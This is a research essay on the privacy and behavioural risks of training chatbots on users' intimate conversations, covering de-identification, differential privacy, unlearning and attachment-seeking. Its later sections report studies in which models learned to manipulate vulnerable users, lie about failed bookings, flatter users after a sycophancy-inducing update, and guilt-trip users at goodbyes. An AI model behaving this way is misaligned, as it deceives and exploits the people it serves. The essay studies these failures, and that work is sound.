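Chatbot websites can leak conversations through the advertising and analytics code on their pages, even without an intruder or a mistake by the user. *Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) measured what this code sends to outside companies. It found that 21 platforms shared conversation titles and nine shared users' exact prompts. Many also shared email addresses, which would let the recipient connect a conversation to a person. Chatbots often generate a title from the first message, so a tracking company could learn that a particular woman had a chat called "Coping with postnatal depression" within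 seconds of her starting it. For most users, leaks like these are probably a bigger danger than a model that repeats what they confided.

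## Can intimate data be made safe before training, or removed afterwards?

A model that repeated the new mother's message without the names Oliver, Mark and St Anne's would do her far less harm than one that repeated every word. Several providers therefore say they de-identify conversations. De-identification costs providers little money, and it prevents some leaks completely, since a model can't memorize a phone number that was never in its training data. But the tools miss many identifiers in informal writing, and an intimate conversation can reveal a lot about someone even if it contains no identifiers.

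### What removal tools miss

The simplest tools search for fixed patterns, such as the form of an email address. Presidio, a free tool from Microsoft, adds software that recognizes names and places. Privacy Filter, which OpenAI uses before contractors read ChatGPT conversations, is a small language model that looks for eight kinds of detail: names, addresses, emails, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers and passwords. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) lists preparing text for model training among the intended uses, but warns that the filter does not guarantee anonymity.

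The filter's success depends heavily on the kind of text. It caught 98% of the identifying words in a standard set of invented examples, but only about 80% in invented medical and legal questions. After the team trained it further on a tenth of the practice questions from the medical and legal set, it caught 96%. OpenAI itself uses a fine-tuned version, which may do better on ChatGPT conversations than the public version would. *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (Uppala, 2026) independently tested the public version and found a similar rate, 82%, on medical questions. The filter did worst on names and addresses, and it failed almost completely on names in Ukrainian and Persian text.

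How much the filter catches depends on the surrounding words. In short test sentences, it caught 92% of phone numbers when a phrase like "my home number is" came just before them, and 32% when the number stood alone. It caught only 41% of home addresses even with such a phrase. De Bourcy and colleagues also found that it missed more when the explanation of a detail came much earlier in the text, as it often would in an hour-long conversation.

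Results for Presidio vary even more. It caught every identifier in *Redacting Personal Data* (2026), a test on résumés, where names and contact details are easy to spot. In *REDACT* (2026), a broader multilingual test, Presidio found 7% of the most sensitive items, while GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found about three-quarters. A provider could use large models like these as filters, but each conversation would cost much more to process.

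A tool built for one kind of document can remove identifiers very well. *Morpheus* (2026) describes a system for Greek medical records that removed 96.6% of 7,937 identifiers. Of the 271 it left, 199 identified institutions, and only three were complete details linked to a patient. But even a hospital's name could help identify a writer who works there.

Researchers who study real intimate chats use human reviewers as well as software. For *DelusionEval* (2026), which uses transcripts of chatbot conversations involving delusions, the team ran Presidio and then had eight people read the selected passages and remove what it had missed. A provider could not do this for millions of conversations, and trying would expose them to many more strangers.

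### What a conversation reveals without a name

Even a filter that removed every explicit identifier would leave in details of the woman's life that could identify her. *Privacy-Aware, Public-Aligned* (2025) found indirect clues throughout medical records, including rare events, mental health problems and contact with the police. The risk of identification grew with the number of reports about a patient. In *Anonpsy* (2026), five psychiatrists compared a psychiatric case with a version that a language model had rewritten without explicit identifiers. They still found the case recognizable because the illness followed the same course.

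*A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) measures this problem with a simulated attacker who knows three facts about a person, searches a de-identified dataset for the record that best matches those facts, and reads the rest of that record. After a commercial tool from Microsoft's Azure service had removed identifiers from a set of patient descriptions, 74% of the original information could still be inferred. The descriptions came from US medical licensing exam questions, which contain more clinical detail than most chats, so the figure for real conversations could be lower.

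Real people are at risk too. In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work, after removing some details. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) shows how a language model with web search could match scientists' descriptions of their projects to their published papers. In *AgentDoxx* (2026), a similar system identified someone with high confidence for 61 of the interviews, although the researchers had no list of true identities to check against. Scientific work leaves public traces that a search engine can find, but postnatal depression usually doesn't, so the person most likely to recognize the woman's story is someone who already knows her.

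The provider already knows whose conversation it is, as does anyone who steals it along with the account details. The danger is attribute inference, in which they use the conversation to infer other facts about the user. Wang and colleagues measured how much can be inferred from a single conversation. They drew 240 profiles from a US health survey, 80 from each of three levels of psychological distress. Claude Sonnet 4.6 played each person, with instructions to volunteer little, and GPT-5.4 played a supportive chatbot that could not see the profile. GPT-5.4 then read each finished conversation and tried to guess 21 attributes, such as age, job, marital status, diagnosis and history of counselling, with up to three guesses for each.

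On average, the model found evidence about nine of the 21 attributes. Its first guess was right for 76.5% of the attributes it tried, and one of its three guesses was right for 94.3%. It therefore recovered 33% of the average profile counting only first guesses, and 41% counting all three. In 239 of the 240 conversations, it recovered at least one of six sensitive facts about mental health, and in 45% it recovered all six. It recovered nearly as much from short conversations as from long ones.

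The figure of 239 is less impressive than it looks because one of the six facts, the person's level of distress, had only three possible values, so three guesses were almost certain to include the right one. The finding mostly holds under a stricter test, since the model's first guess about the person's mental health conditions was right in more than nine conversations out of ten. But anyone who opens a chat about their mental health has already revealed something about it, and the study does not separate facts that the invented users stated from facts that the model deduced.

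Researchers know the right answers when the users are invented. Real conversations with verified medical profiles would be better evidence, but collecting them would expose the people the research is meant to protect. To check their method, Wang and colleagues compared the invented conversations with transcripts of real counselling sessions. Both revealed about nine attributes, but not the same ones. The severity of someone's depression was revealed in 86% of the invented conversations and 27% of the real ones, while the person's sex was revealed in 25% of the invented ones and 86% of the real ones. Chatbot users may therefore give away fewer clinical facts than the study suggests and more of the biographical details that help to identify them. This is uncertain, because the real transcripts came from sessions with human counsellors.

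None of the 21 attributes is a name, a number or an address, so a removal tool would leave nearly all of them in place. The most exposed of the invented users was a married 43-year-old woman with a child at home, a master's degree, a clinical job in a hospital, anxiety and depression. A colleague could probably recognize her from these details without her name. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) argued that no removal tool could solve this problem, because whether a passage is private depends on its context, and a tool that removed everything potentially private might leave almost no text.

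### Limiting what a model can learn from one record

Differential privacy avoids having to decide which words are private. It instead limits how much any one record can change the trained model. As Fazlija, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sensitivity-Aware Language Models*, set out the definition, a training procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $S$ and $S'$ that differ in one record and any set $O$ of possible results,

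$$\Pr[M(S) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(S') \in O] + \delta$$

The probabilities come from random noise that the procedure adds. If $\varepsilon$ is small, training with or without the woman's record produces almost the same range of models, so nobody can learn much about her from the result. The term $\delta$ allows for a small chance that the limit fails, and developers usually set it well below one divided by the number of people in the data.

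Suppose someone who knows the woman thinks there is a 1% chance that her record was in the training data. He then studies the model as closely as he likes. If $\varepsilon = 2$ and we ignore $\delta$, the odds can rise by a factor of at most $e^2$, or about 7.4:

$$\frac{0.01}{0.99} \times 7.4 \approx 0.075$$

Odds of 0.075 to 1 are a probability of about 7%. This is a ceiling for the best possible attack, and real attacks usually achieve much less. But it offers little protection if he was already suspicious, because a suspicion of 50% could rise to 88%.

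Private training changes the ordinary procedure in three ways. In each round, the software takes a batch of $B$ texts and computes, for each text $i$, the adjustment $g_i$ that would make the model better at predicting it. It then *clips* the adjustment, shrinking it if it is larger than a limit $C$, so that no text can have an unusually large effect. Next it adds up the clipped adjustments and adds *random noise*:

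$$\text{update} = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\right) + \text{noise}\right)$$

A pattern that appears in thousands of texts stands out from the noise because it pushes the sum in the same direction each time, while a detail that appears once does not stand out. Finally, the software keeps an *account* of the privacy lost, because each round reveals a little more, and the total gives the $\varepsilon$ for the finished model.

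*Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that later processing cannot weaken the guarantee, as long as that processing does not use the private data again. Ordinary testing offers no such assurance. Zhang and Mireshghallah found that further training on harmless facts made ordinary models leak more of what they had memorized. If a provider did the same further training on a model trained with differential privacy, the original limit on leakage would still hold.

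Training on the same data again adds to the total privacy loss. If a provider kept a conversation for five years and trained one new model on it each year, each at $\varepsilon = 2$, adding the values would give a guarantee of only $\varepsilon = 10$ across the five models. Long retention periods therefore weaken this kind of protection and also expose chats to theft.

### A guarantee for a text is not a guarantee for a person

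The definition leaves the developer to decide what counts as one record. If each text is a record, a guarantee of $\varepsilon = 2$ per text becomes $\varepsilon = 20$ for someone who contributes ten texts. The odds in the earlier example could then rise by a factor of $e^{20}$, about 485 million, which is enough to turn a 1% suspicion into a near-certainty. The model would not necessarily reveal that much, but the guarantee would no longer rule it out. The guarantee is weakest for the people who confide every night, who also have the most to lose.

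The remedy is to treat everything one user has written as a single record and clip its combined effect on the model, so that someone who confided a hundred times has no more influence than someone who confided once. Because a small group of heavy users produced much of the emotional content in OpenAI's logs, this would discard a lot of what the provider hoped to learn. It would also stop those users from dominating what the model learns about intimate conversations.

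Researchers have studied privacy guarantees that cover all of a user's data, but much recent work still protects smaller units. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026), for example, protects individual prompts. Even a user-level guarantee would not cover a secret that several users tell. If the woman's husband and sister also discussed her depression with the chatbot, their records would count separately from hers.

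### What private training costs

The best-known language model trained with differential privacy is Google's VaultGemma, which has 1 billion parameters. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports a guarantee of $\varepsilon \le 2$ and $\delta \le 1.1 \times 10^{-10}$ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. The guarantee does not cover a whole document or author. Google's software could split a long document into several sequences, or include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each sequence separately.

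Within those limits, the protection seems to have worked. The team ran the standard extraction test on about a million passages from the model's training data and found no exact or near-exact copies. Every ordinary Gemma model in the comparison had memorized some passages.

The loss in quality was large. VaultGemma scored 11% on a trivia test, against 40% for the ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size, and 52% on a set of science questions, against 71%. Part of this gap may come from Gemma 3's newer training methods. The team judged VaultGemma roughly as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier, which a company competing to have the best chatbot would find hard to accept.

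Private training can also make a model less truthful. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a model on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, had it write new articles, and checked their claims. On AI topics that were new to the model, 37.7% of its claims were correct after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 33.8% after private training at $\varepsilon = 16$ and 31.6% at $\varepsilon = 8$. The original model scored 32.9% without fine-tuning, so at $\varepsilon = 8$ it had apparently learned almost nothing new about these topics. It tended to make up false claims rather than leave out facts it had failed to learn. That would be dangerous in a chatbot that people ask about antidepressants and breastfeeding.

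The same study also found that private fine-tuning did not noticeably damage what the model already knew. A provider could therefore use ordinary training on public text to teach a model medical facts, and use private training on intimate conversations only to teach it how to respond to people. A good way of responding to shame or grief appears in thousands of conversations, so it should survive clipping and noise better than a rare fact does. This is a guess, and Wu (2026) reports in *DP-SelFT* that private fine-tuning of large models still generally reduces quality a lot.

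The plan would also require the provider to keep the conversations out of pretraining. The VaultGemma team warns that private fine-tuning does not protect text the model has already memorized, and that calling such a model "private" can mislead people.

VaultGemma was trained on web pages, code and scientific articles, not chats. No major provider appears to have announced that it trains its main chatbot on users' conversations with a differential privacy guarantee for each person. Such an announcement would be easy to judge if it included $\varepsilon$, $\delta$ and what counts as one record, but users would learn very little from the term "differential privacy" alone.

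### Replacing real conversations with synthetic ones

A provider could also train a model on synthetic conversations. This exposes no user if the model that writes them has never seen private chats, but the conversations may be unrealistic. Wang's invented users talked too much about symptoms, hedged more than real clients, and changed mood much less from one message to the next. A chatbot trained only on such conversations might be poorly prepared for someone who is joking in one message and desperate in the next.

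The alternative is to fine-tune the writer model on real conversations and have it produce new ones in the same style, but it may copy real people's stories into the new text. When Xin and colleagues tried this with GPT-2 as the writer, their simulated attacker could still recover 48% of the information. That is better than the 74% that was recoverable after using the removal tool, but it is poor protection for text that a company might describe as entirely artificial.

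Training the writer model with differential privacy protected people best, but GPT-4o, acting as a judge, rated the quality of the resulting text 36% lower. On the medical questions, a model did worse with the synthetic patient notes produced this way than with no notes. The writer model was GPT-2, a small model from 2019. A modern model would probably do better, although the noise added for privacy would still hide rare experiences.

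Better private synthetic conversations would be very useful because the privacy guarantee would cover everything the provider did with them. The provider could train any number of models on them without further loss of privacy, and contractors could read and rate them without seeing a real person's chat. To protect heavy users, the provider would have to train the model that writes them with a guarantee for each person. It would also have to delete the original chats, which could otherwise still be stolen or used for other purposes.

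### Deleting a conversation after training

If the woman deletes a chat after a provider has trained a model on it, the only sure way to remove its influence is to retrain the model from scratch without it. Providers are unlikely to do that for one person. They can more easily leave her conversations out of the next model's training data, as long as they can still find them. De-identification can make them hard to find, because once OpenAI has separated a conversation from her account, it may not know which text to remove.

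*Machine unlearning* is an attempt to get the same result with less computation, by changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. Some methods alter only the prompt or the way the software chooses words. Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* that these leave the information in the weights. Other methods change the weights themselves, often by running training in reverse on the unwanted text so that the model gives it a lower probability. These methods usually also include training on other text to preserve the model's general abilities.

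Hu and colleagues tested five methods that change a model's weights to make it forget data. They trained a model to memorize the year of birth, blood type, social insurance number and Canadian postcode of 400 invented people, then used each method to make it forget some of these details. After one method, reverse training, the model typically answered questions about postcodes with nonsense, so an ordinary test would have counted the removal as a success. But reverse training had made the correct characters the least likely ones, so the researchers recovered up to 97% of the postcodes by looking only at letters and digits and picking the *least* likely one at each step.

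This attack needs the probability of every possible next token, so it is a greater danger for models whose weights anyone can download. It also matters to regulators and auditors who have to judge a company's claim to have removed someone's data.

Ordinary compression can undo unlearning too. Companies often make models cheaper to run by rounding their weights to a small number of values. *DurableUn* (Khan and Sohel, 2026) tested seven unlearning methods and found that forgotten content came back when weights were rounded to 4 bits, even in models that had passed a test beforehand. Rounding to 8 bits did no harm. No method combined thorough forgetting, a useful model and resistance to compression.

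*Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) offers an explanation. In a model with 8 billion parameters, unlearning might change a typical weight by about a millionth, while the gap between the rounded values is hundreds of times larger. Most weights therefore round to the same value as they would have before the unlearning.

Hu and colleagues, however, found that compression alone brought back little of their invented personal data. *Forgetting That Sticks* proposes a method designed to survive rounding, and *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports another that remained largely effective at 4 bits for removing books, though somewhat less so for news articles. But these tests used invented records and published text. A researcher can check for a postcode because it is one short string, whereas the woman's story may run through sixty conversations in different words. It is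 unclear what a model would have to forget, or how anyone would confirm that it had.

Unlearning also requires the provider to have the text it wants the model to forget, so a user who asks a company to forget a confession may have to let it keep the confession a while longer. Strong differential privacy for each person would make most unlearning unnecessary, because the model would already be close to one trained without that person's data.

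### Keeping the most sensitive conversations out

Leaving a conversation out of training is much easier than removing its effects later. This is the main advantage of the Sealed Mode that Christakis proposed for health and wellbeing. Besides banning training and advertising, it would use technical barriers to stop the provider's own staff from reading most conversations. Christakis describes this as moving from a "promise-based" boundary to a "constraint-based" one. A provider can quickly rewrite a privacy policy, as OpenAI's changing terms for health conversations show, but it can't so easily read old chats that it has no key to open. Christakis does not prescribe a particular design and says the proposal needs testing.

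Sealed Mode would also be more useful than today's temporary chats for someone who needs help over several weeks. Its separate memory would let the woman return each night without starting again.

The main drawback is weaker safety monitoring, which Christakis wants to preserve. Some monitoring could continue without human readers. Software inside the sealed system could scan for signs of suicidal intent and show the number of a crisis line or alert a contact the user had chosen in advance. But software makes mistakes that a person might catch, such as confusing a short story about suicide with a plan.

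The provider could let trained staff open a conversation when the software detects serious danger. Suppose 1% of the people using Sealed Mode in a given week are in such danger, and the software catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Slightly more than half of the conversations staff opened would belong to people who were not in danger. Many users might accept that in exchange for help in an emergency, but the provider would have to disclose this before they started typing, and some would then say less.

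Sealing the conversations would also make the software harder to improve, since the provider could not train its safety classifiers on them or easily find out what the classifiers had missed. Conversations donated by volunteers could fill only part of that gap. Deleting conversations quickly would destroy evidence. After a suicide, a family might want to know what the chatbot had said, and the provider might have nothing to show them. An encrypted copy on the user's device would help only if the family could open it.

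Someone planning to hurt another person might choose Sealed Mode because nobody would read the conversation. The provider could restrict the mode to health and wellbeing, but software would then have to judge the subject of every chat, and many intimate disclosures, such as an affair, would not clearly qualify. Some people start an ordinary chat and only later begin to confide. A provider could offer to seal the conversation when it turns personal, and protect everything the user had already written in it.

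## Does training on intimate conversations make models seek attachment?

Removing names, limiting memorization and sealing conversations protect the person who confided. But training on intimate conversations could also change how the chatbot treats everyone who uses it later. The model might learn attachment-seeking behaviour, meaning replies that encourage users to bond with the chatbot, depend on it or stay with it, such as professing love or discouraging a goodbye.

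Sycophancy is a related but separate fault. *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can agree with a false mathematical claim without encouraging attachment, or try to form an emotional bond without agreeing with anything. Much of the research measures sycophancy, so it provides only indirect evidence about attachment.

### Three ways it could happen

A model fine-tuned on stored chats learns to imitate the replies in them. Suppose the chatbot told the new mother in the earlier example, "I'm always here for you." If the provider trains on that reply, the next version becomes slightly more likely to write it to someone else. Conversations in which people confide may contain the most affectionate replies.

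If a provider rewards replies that get a thumbs-up, a model can learn to be clingy even when its training data contains no pleas to stay. During reinforcement learning, the model generates different replies, and if lonely users approve of the clingy ones, training makes those more common.

A provider can also train for engagement by rewarding replies after which the user keeps writing or comes back the next day. The user doesn't have to judge the reply, and the provider may reward one the user disliked.

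The remedy depends on what makes a model seek attachment. If it imitates the chatbot's side of the stored conversations, the provider could rewrite that side. If the cause is users' ratings, the provider could ask clinicians to rate the replies instead. If the provider rewards engagement, it has to change what it rewards.

### A toy example

The numbers in this example are invented. A user writes at midnight that she has nobody to talk to. Reply A helps her and suggests that she call a friend tomorrow. Reply B gives the same help but asks her to keep talking. The table shows how many users would approve of each reply.

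| | Approve of reply A | Approve of reply B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | 60% | 50% |
| Lonely users | 50% | 80% |

If lonely users give a share $p$ of all ratings, the average approval rates are

$$A: \; 0.6(1-p) + 0.5p = 0.6 - 0.1p$$

$$B: \; 0.5(1-p) + 0.8p = 0.5 + 0.3p$$

Reply B wins when $0.5 + 0.3p > 0.6 - 0.1p$, or $p > 0.25$. If lonely users are a tenth of all users but rate four times as often as everyone else, they give about 31% of the ratings, which is enough for reply B to win. A model that gives everyone the same reply would then also give reply B to the other nine-tenths of users, who prefer A.

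A model that can tell the two groups apart gets higher average approval by giving A to ordinary users and B to lonely ones, however few lonely users there are. If lonely users provide 2% of the ratings, average approval rises from 59.8%, when everyone gets A, to 60.4%. A developer who watched only the average would see a small improvement.

Intimate disclosures make this kind of targeting possible, because a user who writes that she has nobody reveals which group she belongs to. Opting out of training wouldn't protect her, because the model could have learned the pattern from other people's ratings and needs only her current message to apply it.

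Measuring success by engagement can favour reply B even more. If a reply counts as a success only when the user writes again, reply A counts as a failure when the user takes its advice and goes to bed.

### Evidence on imitation

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested the effects of training models to imitate warm replies. They took 1,617 conversations that ChatGPT users had donated to a public dataset and told GPT-4o to rewrite the chatbot's replies in a warmer style without changing their meaning. Then they fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations.

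On factual and medical questions, the warm models' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals' on average. (The abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 points, which is more than the average for any of the four tests.) The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. When the user stated a mistaken belief, the warm models' error rates were 11 points higher than the originals', mostly because the warm models were more likely to agree with the user.

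The team also trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, concise style. These models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The users' messages were the same in the warm and cold versions, so the style of the replies probably caused the warm models' higher error rates. A provider could therefore train on the new mother's message and still control much of what the model learns from it by choosing the reply paired with it.

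This experiment is only indirect evidence about attachment, because the researchers measured accuracy and agreement, not whether the models asked users to stay. They also filtered out sexual content and sampled evenly from several kinds of request, such as factual and technical questions, so intimate chats were probably a small part of the data. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that companion apps may train on more emotional conversations, which could have stronger effects, but they did not test this.

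Imitation would be a bigger problem if chatbots behaved differently in intimate conversations than in ordinary ones. *Beyond Small Talk* (Kwok, Ning and colleagues, 2026) found some evidence that they do. The researchers had a language model play invented users who disclosed more or less about themselves in a planned order, then compared how four chatbots answered similar messages after different histories. When both the depth of the disclosures and the time spent on them varied, 85 of 416 comparisons showed a significant difference. The clearest differences were in whether the chatbot accepted or challenged the user's account of things.

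These changes can continue after the user changes the subject. In one conversation, a user told GPT-5.6 Sol about panic attacks, then discussed schedules and coursework for several messages. When the user mentioned having to find a project rubric, the chatbot brought up the panic attacks again and suggested asking a trusted adult or counsellor to help look for it. Some people would find that caring and others intrusive.

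The team also compared eight models with human supporters from an older collection of emotional support conversations. All eight scored higher than the humans for agreeing with the user and for trying to keep the conversation going. The second measure can count follow-up questions, which any good listener asks, so a high score doesn't necessarily indicate manipulation. Still, a model fine-tuned on its predecessors' intimate chats would imitate replies that already prolong conversations more than a human supporter's would.

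All these changes happened within single conversations, while the weights stayed the same. A chatbot that becomes warmer as a user confides in it is probably responding to what she has already written, so its warmth isn't a sign that anyone has trained it on her chats.

### Evidence on ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested the kind of targeting in the toy example. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small and now old model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Only the vulnerable users gave good ratings to replies that encouraged the harmful behavior.

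Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else suitable advice. It identified them from character descriptions suggesting they were gullible or too dependent on the therapist. The result also held when the descriptions differed in other ways.

Safeguards helped only partly. Adding examples of safe behaviour did little, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but could also lead to subtler manipulation. In a setting where the chatbot booked travel and the booking system failed, this filter stopped the model from lying that the booking had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead.

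The team also ran public tests for sycophancy and toxicity on the trained models. The therapy model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored about the same as the original model, so a provider that relied on such tests would have missed the problem.

In the experiment, language models played all the users, and the researchers decided in advance that the vulnerable ones would reward harmful replies. The results therefore show that training can teach a model to find and exploit such people if they exist, but not how many there are or whether any commercial chatbot does this. The experiment also tested whether models would encourage harmful acts, not whether they would ask users to stay. I expect the same process would produce pleas to stay if some users rewarded them, but nobody has shown how often real users do.

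The nearest real case is an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, which OpenAI released on April 24 and 25, 2025 and began withdrawing on April 28. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Among other changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the ratings probably made the problem worse because they can favour agreeable replies.

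This evidence against thumbs-up data is weaker than it may sound, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish a comparison with an otherwise identical version without the new reward. It also did not report ratings from intimate conversations separately from ratings of recipes or computer code.

Before the release, OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway. This resembles the toy example, where average approval rises while some users get worse replies.

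Trials like this are another way for users' reactions to shape a chatbot. OpenAI uses ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns from these trials to help decide which version to release. If it chose the version that lonely users came back to most, it could end up with a more attachment-seeking chatbot without training on any conversations. The effect would probably be weaker than training's, because the company is choosing among a few versions instead of adjusting billions of weights.

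### Evidence on engagement

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) is an unusually open account of optimizing a companion app, Chai, for engagement. It describes a small reward model trained on Chai users' conversations. The chatbot wrote four candidate replies to each message, and the reward model picked the one it scored highest. In the most successful version, a reply counted as good if the user sent more messages afterward and did not ask for a different reply. Thirty days later, 30.3% more users were still active than in a group whose chatbot had no reward model.

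The researchers did not check whether the winning replies sought attachment. A funny reply or a good cliffhanger would also keep people writing. They also did not change the chatbot's weights, so the reward model could only select from replies that the chatbot might have written anyway. They planned to use new conversations to retrain the chatbot and the reward model in turn.

Their results also show that lengthening conversations and bringing users back are different goals. A reward model that predicted only whether the user would keep writing made conversations 23.6% longer and raised 30-day retention by 12.1%. One that predicted only whether the user would accept the reply without asking for another made conversations just 3.6% longer but raised retention by 24.7%.

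*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) provides similar evidence from tests of how six popular companion apps respond to goodbyes. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged a few messages with the companion, then said goodbye. In 37% of 1,200 farewells, the companion replied with one of six manipulative tactics, such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss.

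The team then tested these tactics in experiments with 3,300 American adults. Manipulative replies increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times, mainly through curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment. But they also made people more likely to say they would stop using the app. A company that optimized for daily usage might therefore get a clingier chatbot than one that optimized for monthly retention.

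De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, offers a theoretical explanation for why some of these replies are hard to resist. When a companion simulates distress, the user may feel that she is abandoning someone who needs her, as well as losing a source of comfort. If correct, this would explain how a chatbot could keep users talking after they stop enjoying the conversation.

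The goodbye study shows how the apps behave but not why. A companion could beg a user to stay because it learned to from engagement data, because the company instructed it to, or because it picked up the behavior from novels in its pretraining data.

### How chatbots respond to affection

General-purpose chatbots also encourage attachment to some extent. In *INTIMA*, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) sent four models 368 messages based on Reddit users' descriptions of their relationships with chatbots. Another model judged the replies. All four models encouraged companionship more often than they set boundaries.

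The pattern varied with the subject. Claude Sonnet 4 was the most likely to resist when users treated it as a friend or lover, but among the least likely to set boundaries when they described problems such as loneliness or grief. Kaffee and colleagues conclude that companionship behaviour comes from the general training that teaches models to follow instructions. But they did not test the models before that training, so this remains a guess.

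Singh and colleagues ran longer conversations with newer models in *CoMPASS*, published in November 2026. Claude Sonnet 4 played four invented users, including a recently widowed retiree. All four became more attached over as many as 12 exchanges, except in control conversations. The team tested eight models that were free to consumers in April 2026, and scored each reply from 0 (sets a boundary) to 3 (actively encourages attachment).

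When the users escalated in every way at once, six of the eight models encouraged attachment significantly more than in the control conversations. The two exceptions were Claude models. Across all the conversations, average scores ranged from 0.14 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.99 for one of xAI's Grok models. In one of the most extreme replies, Google's Gemini 3 Flash told the widower, "You aren't just a session of data to me."

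The ranking of the models is more reliable than the size of the gaps between them. Claude Sonnet 4 was also the main judge, and it may favour replies that resemble its own. A second judge, GPT-5.2, ranked the models in nearly the same order, but its highest score was 2.4 times its lowest, compared with 7.1 times for Claude Sonnet 4. The two judges disagreed on 10 of the 24 main comparisons between escalating and control conversations.

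Large and small models from the same company scored similarly, so Singh and colleagues suspect that companies' choices in later training matter more than model size. They could not test this because they did not have access to the training data.

All four companies in the study train on consumer chats by default, yet their models scored very differently. Training on users' chats therefore doesn't seem to be enough to make a model encourage attachment strongly. The Claude models are weak evidence for this, because Anthropic switched to an opt-out only in September 2025 and may have used fewer chats. OpenAI is a better example because it has trained on ChatGPT conversations for much longer, but GPT-5 scored 0.40, about half the score of Google's models.

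### What attachment-seeking replies do to users

As part of their study of ChatGPT, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a 981-person trial, one of two large trials that followed chatbot users for about a month. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) describes the trial, which measured outcomes such as loneliness, emotional dependence and problematic use. Kwok and colleagues cite the paper as linking heavier use to all three. This link doesn't establish that chatting caused the problems, since lonely people may choose to chat more.

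Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested the chatbot's behaviour more directly. They adjusted Llama-3.1-70B's internal calculations as it ran to make five versions, whose replies ranged from cold and formal to strongly relationship-seeking. They assigned each of 2,028 British adults one version to talk to briefly every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation.

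On a 100-point scale, people who used the relationship-seeking versions reported about 6 points more sadness when conversations ended than people who used the cold versions. They also felt more understood, by about 10 points. At first they found the chatbot 11 points more engaging, but the difference shrank to 4 points by the twentieth session. They did not find it more helpful, and the researchers found no clear benefit to users' psychological and social health after four weeks.

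These differences are between warm versions and deliberately cold ones, so they probably overstate the effect of making an ordinary chatbot warmer. Moderately relationship-seeking versions produced the most attachment, so more warmth didn't always increase it.

Because the appeal fades, a first-week thumbs-up used for training would overstate how much the user will like the same behaviour a month later. It also wouldn't reflect her growing sadness at saying goodbye. Kirk and colleagues make a similar point about the short-term preferences that companies typically use to train models.

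The trial also suggests a possible feedback loop. It found some evidence that relationship-seeking versions made people more comfortable sharing personal information, though the effect was small, at about 2.5 points. If a provider trained on the resulting conversations and this made the next model more relationship-seeking, users might then disclose more to that model. Nobody has established that such training makes models more relationship-seeking.

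### Other explanations

A company can make a chatbot seek attachment without any user data. Kirk and colleagues did it by adjusting a model's internal calculations, and *Who Is Your Ideal Companion?* (2026) describes prompts meant to steer models towards particular attachment styles. Ibrahim and colleagues found that instructing models to be warm also reduced their accuracy, though less consistently than fine-tuning did. To make GPT-4o less sycophantic quickly, OpenAI first changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions that come before a conversation.

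Fiction is another possible source of attachment-seeking behavior. Irvine and colleagues fine-tuned Chai's chatbot on novels and other literature because they found that ordinary dialogue made it bland. Characters in novels often beg their lovers not to leave, so a model could learn to write such pleas without being trained on real users' conversations.

These explanations may account for a lot of what companion apps do, since their makers want characters who act like friends and partners. But they don't rule out an effect of user data. A company may choose a persona because users rated it highly or came back more often.

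The same conversations can also teach a model to avoid seeking attachment. According to Cox, reviewers in Project Lily already train ChatGPT to be less sycophantic and less humanlike. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* to refine its training and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy. Real intimate chats could be especially useful for this, since invented ones are hard to make realistic.

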